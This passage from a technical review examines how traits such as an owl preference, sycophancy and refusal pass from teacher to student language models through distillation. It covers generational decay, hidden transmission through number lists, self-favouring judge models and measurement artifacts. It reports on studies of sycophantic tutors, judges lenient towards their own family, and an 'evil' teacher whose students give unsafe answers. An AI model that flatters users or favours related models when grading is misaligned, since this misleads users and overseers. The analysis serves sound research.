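|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 100 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 73 | 58 |
| B | 97 | 100 | 58.3 | 18.3 | 80 | 58 |
| C | 87 | 100 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 71 | 56 |
| All three | – | 100 | 55.6 | 21.1 | 75 | 57.5 |

The base model mentioned an owl in none of its 300 answers, so 21.1% is well above the rate for an untrained model. The rates for single lines are imprecise, though. For line A, the 95% interval for the tenth generation's increase over the base model is 7 to 35 percentage points.

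### Why the first slope does not compound

If the base serves as the second teacher, and its students also never mention owls, the transmission ratio for the first round is 0.556. Some biological models assume that such a factor stays constant. In *An improved transmissibility model to detect transgenerational transmitted environmental effects*, for example, the difference between two lines of animals shrinks by the same factor in every generation. With a constant factor of 0.556, the owl rate after ten rounds would be

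0.556¹⁰ = 0.003, or 0.3%

That is less than one answer in 180, and the three tenth-generation students actually mentioned owls in 38. The average factor over the last nine rounds is much higher:

(21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) = 0.90

A constant factor of 0.90 doesn't fit the whole line either, because it would have left the first students at 90%.

Social scientists face the same problem when they study income over several generations. Stuhler (2025), in *Multigenerational Inequality*, calls it the "iterated regression fallacy" to square a parent–child slope and expect the slope for grandchildren. One of Stuhler's models shows what goes wrong. Income y depends on an endowment e, such as skill, and on luck, and only the endowment passes from parent to child:

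y = ρ·e + luck

child's e = λ·(parent's e) + luck

When all the variables have the same variance, the correlation between the incomes of parent and child is ρ²λ, and across k generations it is ρ²λᵏ. The factor ρ² appears only once because all of the luck in a parent's income is lost in the first generation. With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.7, the parent–child correlation is 0.45. If the correlation were multiplied by 0.45 each generation, it would fall below 0.1 in three generations, but under the formula it takes six.

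The owl rates fit this pattern if λ is 0.90 and ρ² is 0.62, although two free parameters can always match two rates. The teachers named owls in all 180 of their answers, so what the first students failed to inherit can't be luck. It would have to be some part of the teachers' habit that number lists do not transmit.

The factor of 0.90 per round is an average. It was about 0.86 between the first and fifth generations and 0.93 between the fifth and tenth, so the decline slowed. Stuhler shows that a decline can slow like this when several inherited components fade at different speeds, because the more durable ones make up a growing share of what remains. The keyword rates are too noisy to confirm a particular curve, but the decline measured by the probe also slowed, with its factor rising from 0.955 per round to 0.985.

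Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears. Vo and colleagues found that a curve with a floor fits the owl rates slightly better than steady decay towards zero, but the fitted floor is 23%, and the tenth generation's rate was already below that. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a floor. *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) models repeated distillation in which every student starts from the same settings, and finds a single stable end point. If owl preferences behaved like that, lines founded by an owl teacher and by the base model would end up with the same owl rate, close to zero, though this could take a very long time. A power law fitted to the probe scores of the first seven generations predicted the next three to within 0.2 points, and it implies that 45% of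 the teacher's score would remain after a hundred generations.

### Why the first round is different

The obvious difference is the training material. The first teachers learned from conversations in which the right answer was always an owl, so they may have acquired a direct habit of naming owls when asked a question. Their students could get the preference only through numbers. From the second round on, both teacher and student had learned from numbers, so anything that numbers can't transmit had already been lost in the first round.

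A second difference is that the teachers' score was at its ceiling. Geneticists often assume that a yes-or-no trait appears when a hidden, normally distributed liability passes a threshold, as *Integrated analysis of direct and proxy genome wide association studies* explains for Alzheimer's disease. If a model mentions an owl whenever a similar hidden tendency passes a threshold, a rate of 55.6% puts the average tendency 0.14 standard deviations above the threshold, and a rate of 21.1% puts it 0.80 below. On this assumption, the average fell by 0.94 standard deviations over the last nine rounds. Nobody can calculate how far it fell in the first round, because a rate of 100% fits any average far enough above the threshold.

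The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the probe score has no ceiling and also fell most in the first round, by about 25% of the teacher's score compared with about 3% per round afterwards. But this comparison slightly favours the teachers, because the direction v comes from owl teachers.

### Silent without the system prompt

A system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually to give the model a role. Qwen's default prompt contains the names of the model and its developer, and an instruction to be helpful. All the students were trained with this prompt, and the tests reported above also included it. Vo and colleagues then repeated the tests with an empty system prompt.

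The tenth-generation students never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, yet their probe scores were still positive on every question, at about 30% of the usual level. Nearly all of this drop in mentions happened in the first generation, when students mentioned owls in 2 of 180 answers, compared with 144 for their teachers. The first-round transmission ratio is therefore 0.01 without the default prompt, compared with 0.56 with it, for the same models and questions. What the students learned depends on the prompt far more than what the teachers learned does. This suggests that the students did not simply get a weaker version of the teachers' habit, and it supports the idea that the change of training material matters.

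*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports the same dependence after one round. With the default prompt in both training and testing, students mentioned owls in 17.3% of answers. Removing the prompt only from the test lowered the rate to 1.1%, about the same as the untrained model's 1.3%. Using a prompt that named the model as Claude in both training and testing raised the owl rate to 36.6% but cut the rate for cats from 29.8% to 1.2%. For cats and eagles, switching on the student's trained parameters only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. The student seems to have learned to shift its activity when that name appears.

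*Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* describes gene variants that affect a trait in one environment but not in another. To test whether the owl preference was hidden in this way, Vo and colleagues took the average difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the base, and added it to the base's activity at every token the base generated. With the largest shift they report in detail, the base mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with an empty one. With shifts taken from the control line, it never mentioned owls.

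Adding the shift is enough to make a model talk about owls without the system prompt, but that doesn't prove that the silent student still has the whole preference. Vo and colleagues recorded the shift while the default prompt was present. With the prompt gone, the student's own movement in the teachers' direction is less than a third as large and may be too small to affect its answers. The added shift was also large, at 93% of the size of the activity it was added to. Adding half as much produced owls in only 6% of answers without the prompt.

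### Behaviour or activation as the trait score

With an empty system prompt, a tenth-generation student scores 0% on behaviour but clearly above zero on the probe. For most purposes, behaviour should count as the trait score, because traits like sycophancy and refusal matter for their effect on what a model writes. But the score is incomplete without the system prompt used in the test. A study that tests only with an empty prompt could report that nothing was inherited, even though a user with the default prompt would see owls in a fifth of the answers.

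The probe is a poor substitute because it measures how far a model has moved in the owl teachers' direction, and owl training may have changed other things as well. Vo and colleagues followed another line whose teacher filled most of its number replies with words. Only 444 of the 30,000 replies passed the filter, too few to transmit a detectable preference. The students in that line still scored 25 to 31 on the probe with the default prompt, about the same as the silent students of the main lines scored without that prompt (26 to 31). Yet the shift from the line's tenth-generation student produced no owls at any of the three main doses. A probe score of 28 can evidently occur with or without a usable preference for owls. The probe also requires access to the teachers' activations, which a developer who trained on someone else's text would not have.

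An internal measure may still be better for predicting later generations. *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models* notes that for traits such as counts or yes-or-no outcomes, the usual predictions from heritability hold on the hidden scale but not on the observed one. The probe declined more smoothly than the owl rate, but whether it predicts what a student will pass on is untested. Vo and colleagues suggest testing this directly by continuing a line after the keyword test has stopped finding owls and seeing whether the preference returns.

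### How far the decay rate generalises

The three lines are not a random sample. Vo and colleagues fixed line A's random seed in advance but chose lines B and C because so many of their teachers' replies passed the filter. They also compared eight teachers that differed only in their seed and always named owls. The filter kept 61 to 97% of the replies from six of them and about 2% from the other two. Students trained on fewer replies pick up much less of the preference. On an older set of questions, line A's first student mentioned owls in 36.7% of answers after training on all its data, but in 3.9% after training on 444 examples. With randomly chosen teachers, the preference would probably have weakened more, on average, in the first round.

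Every student also started from the same model, so only the numbers could pass anything on to the next generation. Developers often continue training an existing model instead, which can strengthen traits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained models repeatedly on text that openly showed a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. When each round of supervised training restarted from the original model, the traits mostly held steady or faded, and with enough data the mystical tone lasted at least 20 rounds. When each round continued from the previous model and used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers over the original model's, both traits often grew stronger. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this, even with DPO.

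A preference for owls is also harmless and easy to detect, and Vo and colleagues studied it in only one model. The factor of 0.90 per round may be quite different for sycophancy or refusal, which earlier training has already shaped in the model every student starts from.

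## How the test can create or hide resemblance

Every slope and ratio so far compares measured scores, which reflect both a model's real tendency and effects specific to one test. These effects can make students look more or less like their teachers than they are.

### Random error flattens the slope

Suppose a teacher refuses 20% of 200 harmful prompts. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. The standard deviation of such rates, in percentage points, is

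√(20 × 80 / 200) = 2.8

If the teachers' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, then

reliability = 5² / (5² + 2.8²) = 25/33 = 0.76

When the teachers' scores contain random error, some teachers score high partly by luck, and their students don't inherit the luck. On average, the measured slope of student scores against teacher scores equals the true slope times the reliability of the teachers' scores. With a reliability of about 0.76, a true slope of 0.5 is measured as 0.38. Error in the students' scores is less harmful because it scatters the points around the line without biasing its slope.

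Reliability also depends on how much the teachers differ. With the same 200 prompts, it would be only 0.33 if the teachers' true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, but 0.98 if the standard deviation were 20 points. A survey of similar teachers can therefore find a shallow slope even if distillation copies everything. Using 1,000 prompts instead of 200 would raise the reliability in the original example from 0.76 to 0.94.

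The usual correction divides the measured slope by the reliability, which turns 0.38 back into 0.5. But a researcher who wrongly put the reliability at 0.5 would get a slope of 0.76. The division also increases the standard error, in this case from 0.10 to 0.13.

Asking the same questions repeatedly can make results look more reliable than they are. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) put 225 value dilemmas to 20 models at least 30 times each. The models ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the answers barely varied. Counting every answer as independent would have raised the sample from 225 to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeats measure how consistently a model answers these dilemmas, but not how it would score on others.

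The correction isn't always appropriate, either. Someone who scores a new teacher on the same 200 prompts to predict its student's score should use the uncorrected 0.38, because the new teacher's score will contain the same kind of error.

### Errors that teacher and student share

So far we have assumed that the luck in a teacher's score is unrelated to its student's score. This assumption can fail when both answer the same prompts. Suppose the 200 prompts happen to include many about picking locks, which one teacher and its student both refuse to discuss although they refuse little else. Both scores are then too high for the same reason. A quirk in the prompts changes the slope when it affects a teacher and its own student more than other pairs. If it raises every model's score equally, it changes only the intercept.

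If z is the teacher's true score, β the true slope, u the error in the teacher's score and v the error in the student's, then

measured slope = [β·Var(z) + Cov(u, v)] / [Var(z) + Var(u)]

The same formula is easier to read as a weighted average:

measured slope = reliability × β + (1 − reliability) × k

where k = Cov(u, v)/Var(u) is the slope of the students' errors on the teachers' errors. With β = 0.5 and a reliability of 0.76, the measured slope is 0.38 if the errors are unrelated (k = 0) and 0.62 if students repeat their teachers' errors in full (k = 1). At k = 0.5 the two biases cancel and the slope is right by accident. If students inherit nothing but repeat every error, the slope is still 0.24. Dividing by the reliability makes matters worse here, since it turns 0.62 into 0.82.

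Language models share errors, at least on exam questions, partly just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each fail 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and a test has equally many of both. Each model fails 30% overall. Multiplying these overall rates suggests that both will fail on 9% of questions, but the expected figure is 13%, because both fail more often on the hard questions. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, allowed for this in a test of 18 models. For each pair, they measured each question's difficulty by the failure rate of the other 16 models, then counted only the joint failures that this difficulty did not predict. An excess remained within families, most clearly among the Llama models, and also between some models from different developers.

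These results don't show how large k is for sycophancy or refusal, but they matter when checking whether a student gives in on the same questions as its teacher. Almost any two models will seem related if the comparison doesn't account for question difficulty.

Separate prompt sets remove most of the problem. A researcher can split the prompts at random, score the teachers on one half and the students on the other. The quirks of each half then enter only one of the two scores, so k is zero on average and only the flattening remains. Scoring the teachers on both halves takes care of that as well:

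true slope = Cov(T₁, S₂) / Cov(T₁, T₂)

Here T₁ and T₂ are a teacher's scores on the two halves, and S₂ is its student's score on the second. On average the numerator is β·Var(z) and the denominator is Var(z), so their ratio estimates β without a separate estimate of reliability. The split must be random, because halves on different subjects could measure different traits. Splitting the test doesn't remove errors that both halves share, such as a bias in whatever grades the answers.

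### Judges and their relatives

The sycophancy regression and the harm-avoidance ratios needed no grader because the models picked from fixed options. The conditional refusal and misalignment results depended on a language model as judge, and such judges can disagree badly.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student then pressed for agreement by citing class notes, misusing jargon or asking not to be told they were wrong. The same two models judged whether the tutor's next reply was sycophantic. They disagreed on 530 of 4,529 replies (11.7%). Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 themselves and called 520 sycophantic.

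| Tutor | Sycophantic according to GPT-5.2 (%) | According to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | After human review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

The GPT-5.2 judge flagged none of GPT-5.2's 322 sycophantic replies. Kasneci and Kasneci think this is mainly because of its threshold for flagging, since it also missed 200 of 210 sycophantic replies by Claude. But those 210 seem to be only the replies that people reviewed, which leaves out most of the ones that both judges had flagged. Across all of Claude's replies, the GPT-5.2 judge flagged 120, compared with about 317 in the final labels. It caught more than a third of Claude's lapses and none of GPT-5.2's, so it was lenient in general and even more lenient towards its own model. Both judges can also miss the same lapse. In a sample of 98 replies that both had passed, human reviewers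 overturned 10.

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model has little effect on the slope. If it catches 40% of the sycophantic replies from each model, all the scores shrink by the same factor, which cancels out. But if it catches 60% of the teachers' sycophantic replies and only 30% of the students', the slope is half what it should be. A judge that is lenient towards one teacher may also be lenient towards that teacher's student, which is the kind of shared error described above.

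In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that judge models favour students trained on their own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students. The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average it gets from both teachers in the contest. If GPT-4o prefers its student's answers 62% of the time and Gemini prefers them 38% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 12-point excess is 24% of that average.

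The score was 23.6% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is not universal. It was also weaker when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. The score was 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when they were from older series by the same developers. However, the original teachers still favoured students trained on text written by their own distilled students, by 19 to 22%.

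The training method also affected the score, which fell to 5.2% when the students learned through DPO. In those runs the teacher only chose between sampled answers, so the students had less of its writing to imitate. Style seems to account for much of the effect. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, but a small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

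A judge may favour a related model's answers because they are better. Two studies from 2026 control for this by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four model families judge one another's answers in pairs. Qwen answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% on average from the other three. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families, mostly measured the quality of the answers. It made the Yi judge look unbiased because Yi's answers were weak. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55.4% of verdicts, so a verdict based on only one order is unreliable.

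Newer judges still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors and ranked all eight answers to each question. Although the names were hidden, each model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Older results are more mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers while Llama 3 8B underrated its own.

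Choosing a judge from another developer may not be enough to avoid bias. Kuai and colleagues measured how often a judge and a model failed on the same questions, beyond what difficulty predicted. The more often this happened, the less often the answers the judge accepted from that model were correct. The rank correlation was about 0.5, and it held on questions from different subjects. Most of this work concerns answer quality. The tutoring study is the only one here about a trait, and it has just two judges, so the size of the bias in trait scores is still largely unknown.

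### Sycophancy tests that disagree

Even a perfectly reliable score may not measure the trait a researcher has in mind. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* compares seven metrics across 14 models. The "sycophancy rate" is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user suggests a wrong one, and the "regression rate" is the share it abandons when the user suggests the right one. The two correlate at only 0.51, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

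That figure is less alarming than it looks. A model that drops a correct answer just after the user has agreed with it isn't flattering the user, so the regression rate probably reflects instability or confusion. The rate also averages only 4.5%, compared with 19.5% for the sycophancy rate, so models have little room to differ on it. Still, a test that counted every change of answer as sycophancy would combine the two behaviours.

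Results differ more seriously between two kinds of pushback, though most people would call both sycophancy tests. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) had models judge short moral stories, then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback, in which the user either stated the opposite opinion or only disputed the answer. The ranking of ten models stayed much the same across different wordings of an opinion (average correlation 0.82) and across different wordings of a dispute (0.88), but the average correlation between opinions and disputes was −0.01. GPT-5-mini, for example, changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild dispute.

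All 11 objections in the regression of fifteen students were disputes, in which the user never proposed another answer, so the result may not apply to yielding to a stated opinion. It would be worse to score teachers on a test with opinions and students on a test with disputes, because the slope would then be close to zero even if every student were an exact copy of its teacher.

The answer format also affects the measured correlation. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or a no instead of a free reply, the correlation between opinions and disputes rose to 0.65. But pressure also made the models more likely to say "no", whatever the question. Counting only the phrasing in which a changed verdict meant "yes" lowered the correlation to 0.34.

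A raw rate of changed answers can mislead because a model may change its answers even without pushback. On the longer problems in a separate arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when the user merely asked again. If student and teacher are both inconsistent in this way, a test without a no-pushback control would count their inconsistency as shared sycophancy.

### Wording, order and format in value tests

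Tests of stated values have no right answers, so small features of the question can change the score a lot. Didenko and colleagues varied the topic, the model's role, the language and the temperature. The share of answers on one side of a value scale shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

If a change of wording moves all models equally, the slope stays the same. The mean shift changes only if teachers and students get different versions, because a common shift cancels out when both get the same one. But on one of the two value scales, the most role-sensitive model shifted 6.5 times as much as the least sensitive one. The stable ranking may also be partly due to the order of the options, which was fixed in the main run. The counted answer was the second option in 129 of the 141 cases where a word-based check could identify it, so a model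 that tends to pick the second option would keep a high rank even when the topic or language changed.

Wording can change the direction of a result. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to a political questionnaire in several languages. Only one of five models showed a robust negative shift on the economic scale between English and Spanish with the official wording, but four did when the statements were paraphrased.

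The standard way to correct for order effects is to ask each question with the options in both orders and average the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that averaging can hide these effects. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in each order, so it chose each value exactly 50% of the time on average, the same as a model with no preference between them. Over 18 dilemmas, they computed an index that is 0 if a model is evenly split on every question and 1 if it always takes the same side.

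| Model and access route | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription client | 61 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct access without reasoning | 39 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 22 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, client with a small token budget | 100 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 22 | 0.63 |

A habit of choosing the same letter can therefore bias the slope in either direction. If the test averages over both answer orders, students with this habit all score 50%, and the slope is zero whatever their teachers value. If the test uses only one order, a shared letter habit can look like shared values, as may have happened with the option numbers in the survey experiment. The access route matters for the same reason the system prompt mattered for the owl preference.

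Agreement scales have a similar weakness. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on 29 psychological questionnaires. Such questionnaires usually mix statements that express a trait with statements that express its opposite. People who agree with one kind tend to reject the other, with correlations of about −0.7 to −0.8. Among the models the correlations were +0.6 to +0.8, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with both. If a questionnaire included only one kind, a student that had inherited only a habit of agreeing would seem to have inherited its teacher's values.

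A model's values profile on a questionnaire can be almost unrelated to its profile in free replies. In *STONIC* (2026), Didenko and colleagues presented the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations in three formats: rating an action, choosing between actions and replying freely. They also gave the models a standard values questionnaire. The median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its free-reply profile was 0.04. Any report of a transmission slope for "values" should therefore state the format used to measure them.

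### Percentages and log-odds

A slope also depends on the units of the score. A rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so equal changes in a model's underlying tendency produce smaller changes in the rate near either limit. Log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], have no such limits. In the invented example below, distillation divides every teacher's odds by four.

| Teacher's rate (%) | Student's rate (%) | Teacher's log-odds | Student's log-odds |
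|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 5.9 | −1.39 | −2.77 |
| 50.0 | 20.0 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 80.0 | 50.0 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 94.1 | 80.0 | 2.77 | 1.39 |

The slope is 1 everywhere in log-odds, but in percentages it is 0.47 between the first two teachers, 1.0 between the next two and 2.1 between the last two. Using percentages, someone studying mild teachers would conclude that students inherit about half of each difference between teachers, and someone studying extreme teachers would conclude that students double it, although the process is the same.

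The units make little difference when all the rates are near the middle. For the Qwen2.5-7B students in the harm-avoidance experiment, the ratio is 0.88 in percentages and 0.85 in log-odds. They matter far more for the sycophancy students trained with the labels both ways round, because several of those rates are below 1%. Converting the published rates gives these ratios:

| Larger and smaller teacher | Ratio in percentages | Ratio in log-odds |
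|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B, OLMo-2-7B | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The largest ratio is about 25 times the smallest in percentages, but less than 5 times in log-odds. In percentages, the students of the Llama pair seemed to differ less than their teachers, but in log-odds the difference is amplified as much as it is in the Qwen3-4B pair. Much of the apparent variation in transmission therefore came from the measurement scale. Some remains in log-odds, where the sixth pair, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, still has a ratio of about −6.

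Log-odds have their own weakness, which is that a few answers can change them a lot when a rate is near 0% or 100%. Two of the students above yielded in 0.2% and 0.5% of conversations, which are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 72%. A model that never shows the behaviour has log-odds of minus infinity, so researchers have to adjust its score, for instance by adding half an answer to both the count of answers that show the behaviour and the count of those that don't. The result then depends on the adjustment.

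If two teachers both refuse all 200 prompts, converting their scores to different units cannot separate them. The answer format affects how often scores reach such a limit. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), scores for moral judgments were at one end of the scale in 81% of cases when models answered in a free sentence, and in 57% when they chose a label.

The choice of questions can make a student look less like its teacher than it is. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times before adding a user's opinion. When the model's answers had been divided, a fairly confident opinion changed its verdict about 40 points more often than when all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on its ten most divided questions and by 25 points overall. A small student is likely to know less than its large teacher and so be unsure of more questions. Its mean shift could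 then be larger, making it look more sycophantic, even if the two models yield equally often when equally unsure.

Log-odds are the better scale for comparing transmission from mild and extreme teachers, if training multiplies the odds of a behaviour, as DPO does in theory. Percentages are better for estimating how many users will get a sycophantic answer. They are also the right units for a Price equation about the average rate, because converting the average of several models' log-odds back to a percentage does not give their average rate.

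## Designing a study that isolates the teacher's effect

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 each have part of what is needed to isolate the teacher's effect. The sycophancy regression used nine teachers, but they weren't trained for the experiment. Tang and Yen trained theirs, but only a few. Tang, Anand and Paulo had 102 teachers with a preference for dogs, but all came from one small base model and most scored near the maximum. A better study would train many teachers from several base models to show clearly different amounts of a trait that matters.

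### Teachers with traits set by training

To study sycophancy, an experimenter could take five open base models from different developers and train eight teachers from each: three to be more sycophantic, by different amounts, three to be less sycophantic, and two as controls. The experimenter can then estimate the slope by comparing teachers that started as the same model. This limits confounding, as the within-family pairs of Blank and colleagues did. All 40 teachers should go through the same kind of training, because the training route made a difference in the experiment on stated values.

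The teachers' scores also have to differ enough. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), twelve risk-averse teachers, made by giving four models three versions of a written character description, all scored between 0.84 and 0.88 on the main test, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. If students' scores scattered around the fitted line by 0.06, a slope estimated from these twelve teachers would have a standard error of about 1.4, which is too large for a quantity that probably lies between 0 and 1. The study also had risk-seeking and risk-neutral teachers, which scored near zero. Including them would make the slope far more precise, but with scores only near 0 and 0.86, the data couldn't show whether the relation is linear in between. Training teachers by different amounts can provide the intermediate scores needed to check this.

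Each model family needs its own controls, because text from an unmodified teacher can change a student with a different base model, as happened with Granite.

### The same lessons for every student

All 40 teachers then answer the same prompts, and the experimenter keeps the same number of answers from each, because that number strongly affects how much of a teacher's behaviour its students pick up. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* reports an experiment in which a teacher instructed to be evil wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on 10,000 lists gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time, and students trained on 40,000 lists from the same teacher did so 33.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the control. More training was only part of the reason. In a related test that fixed the total number of training examples at 60,000, preferences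 came through more strongly when more of the examples were distinct.

The experimenter trains a fresh copy of each of the five base models on each set of answers. That makes 200 distillation pairs, or 600 training runs with three seeds per pair. Without repeated runs, the experimenter can't tell whether a surprising student reflects its particular combination of teacher and base or chance in training. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the same limitation in a study with one observation for each combination of conditions, where the most detailed interaction can't be separated from random error. Some teachers may need more repeats than others. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that independently trained students differ more when their teacher's answers are noisier.

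Ideally, different seeds should be used both for generating the teacher's text and for training the student. Yang, Lai and colleagues, whose results appear below, had each teacher answer all the problems three times and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Averaging the results of the three students reduced the random variation from both steps.

Finally, every model should take the same test, apart from the random split of prompts that keeps teachers and students from sharing errors. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with four kinds of software around the model. The choice of benchmark explained more of the variation than anything else in the design. Differences between models that held across benchmarks explained 1.5%, while differences that changed with the benchmark explained 1.9%. Even small changes to a test can matter. When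 Tang and Yen gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, one student used it in 8.6% of scenarios, up from 4.4%.

### What the statistical model estimates

The results can go into one equation:

student's score = a + β·(teacher's score) + B + F + R

Here a is a constant and β is the transmission slope. B is the effect of the student's base model, or how far students with that base score above or below the rest, regardless of teacher. F is a bonus or penalty for pairs in which teacher and student come from the same family. R is what remains for a particular pair. The experimenter can also give each teacher family its own constant, so that β compares only teachers from the same base.

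*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used a fully crossed design of this kind, though with existing teachers and accuracy in mathematics as the trait. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 problems, and five base models learned from each teacher's solutions. The published table contains enough data to estimate every term.

The base model has a very large effect on a student's score. Averaged over all eleven teachers, students based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.0% and students based on Qwen-3-14B scored 71.5%. This difference can't bias the slope because every base model was trained with every teacher. It would have biased the slope if the best teachers had taught only the Qwen students.

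Crossing students with teachers also separates a teacher's general quality from its match with a particular student. The four Qwen students scored 7.1 points higher on average with the five Qwen teachers than with the other six. The Llama student also scored 5.7 points higher with Qwen teachers, so F, the effect of shared family, is only about 1.4 points. This estimate depends on a single student from outside the Qwen family.

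For trained teachers, F alone would miss the main way a shared base matters. Suppose the slope of student score on teacher score is 0.7 within a family and 0.3 across families. A teacher 20 points above average then raises students from its own family by 8 points more than other students, and a teacher 20 points below average lowers them by 8 points more. The two effects cancel, so F comes out as zero even though family matters. The equation therefore needs a separate β for pairs in the same family.

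### Why the number of teachers limits precision

Some of R is common to all of a teacher's students. A teacher might write unusually long answers, for example, or its training might have changed something besides the trait. Adding students doesn't average this out, because every one of them learns from the same teacher. If σ_T is the spread (standard deviation) of this common part and σ_P the spread of the part specific to each pair, then with m students for each of n teachers

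standard error of β ≈ √(σ_T² + σ_P²/m) / (s·√n)

where s is the spread of the teachers' scores. More students shrink only σ_P²/m, while more teachers shrink the whole expression. The table assumes that the square root in the numerator, the residual spread, is 6 points.

| Teachers | Standard error, teacher spread of 10 points | Standard error, teacher spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
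| 15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With a teacher spread of 10 and a true slope of 0.2, a typical study of 15 teachers would give a 95% interval for the slope of about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes zero. With 40 teachers, the interval would only just exclude zero. Doubling the teacher spread narrows the interval as much as quadrupling the number of teachers, which is a strong reason to train the teachers to differ.

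Adding more student bases to the study by Yang and colleagues would barely improve its estimate of how student accuracy depends on teacher accuracy. In their table, σ_T is about 5.3 points and σ_P only 1.9. The slope of student accuracy on teacher accuracy is 0.36 with a standard error of 0.24, so the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.90. An unlimited supply of new student bases would lower the standard error only to 0.235. Treating the 55 pairs as independent would understate it at 0.11 and give an interval from 0.14 to 0.57, which excludes zero. The slope also depends mostly on one teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose students did worst with every base. Without that teacher, the slope falls to 0.06.

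If 600 runs are too many, cutting student bases or seeds is better than cutting teachers. An experimenter could train each teacher's students from the teacher's own base and one other, using one seed for most teacher-base pairs and extra seeds for a random subset. This would take about 100 runs and keep all 40 teachers, but it would estimate the base and family effects less well.

### What nine teachers can rule out

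*LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the performance of teachers and their students. The task was to diagnose faults in a motor-driven hinge from simulated test records. In November 2026, eleven large models wrote explanations of the diagnoses, and a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on each model's explanations. For the nine teachers with complete scores of their own, the rank correlation between teacher and student performance was −0.07.

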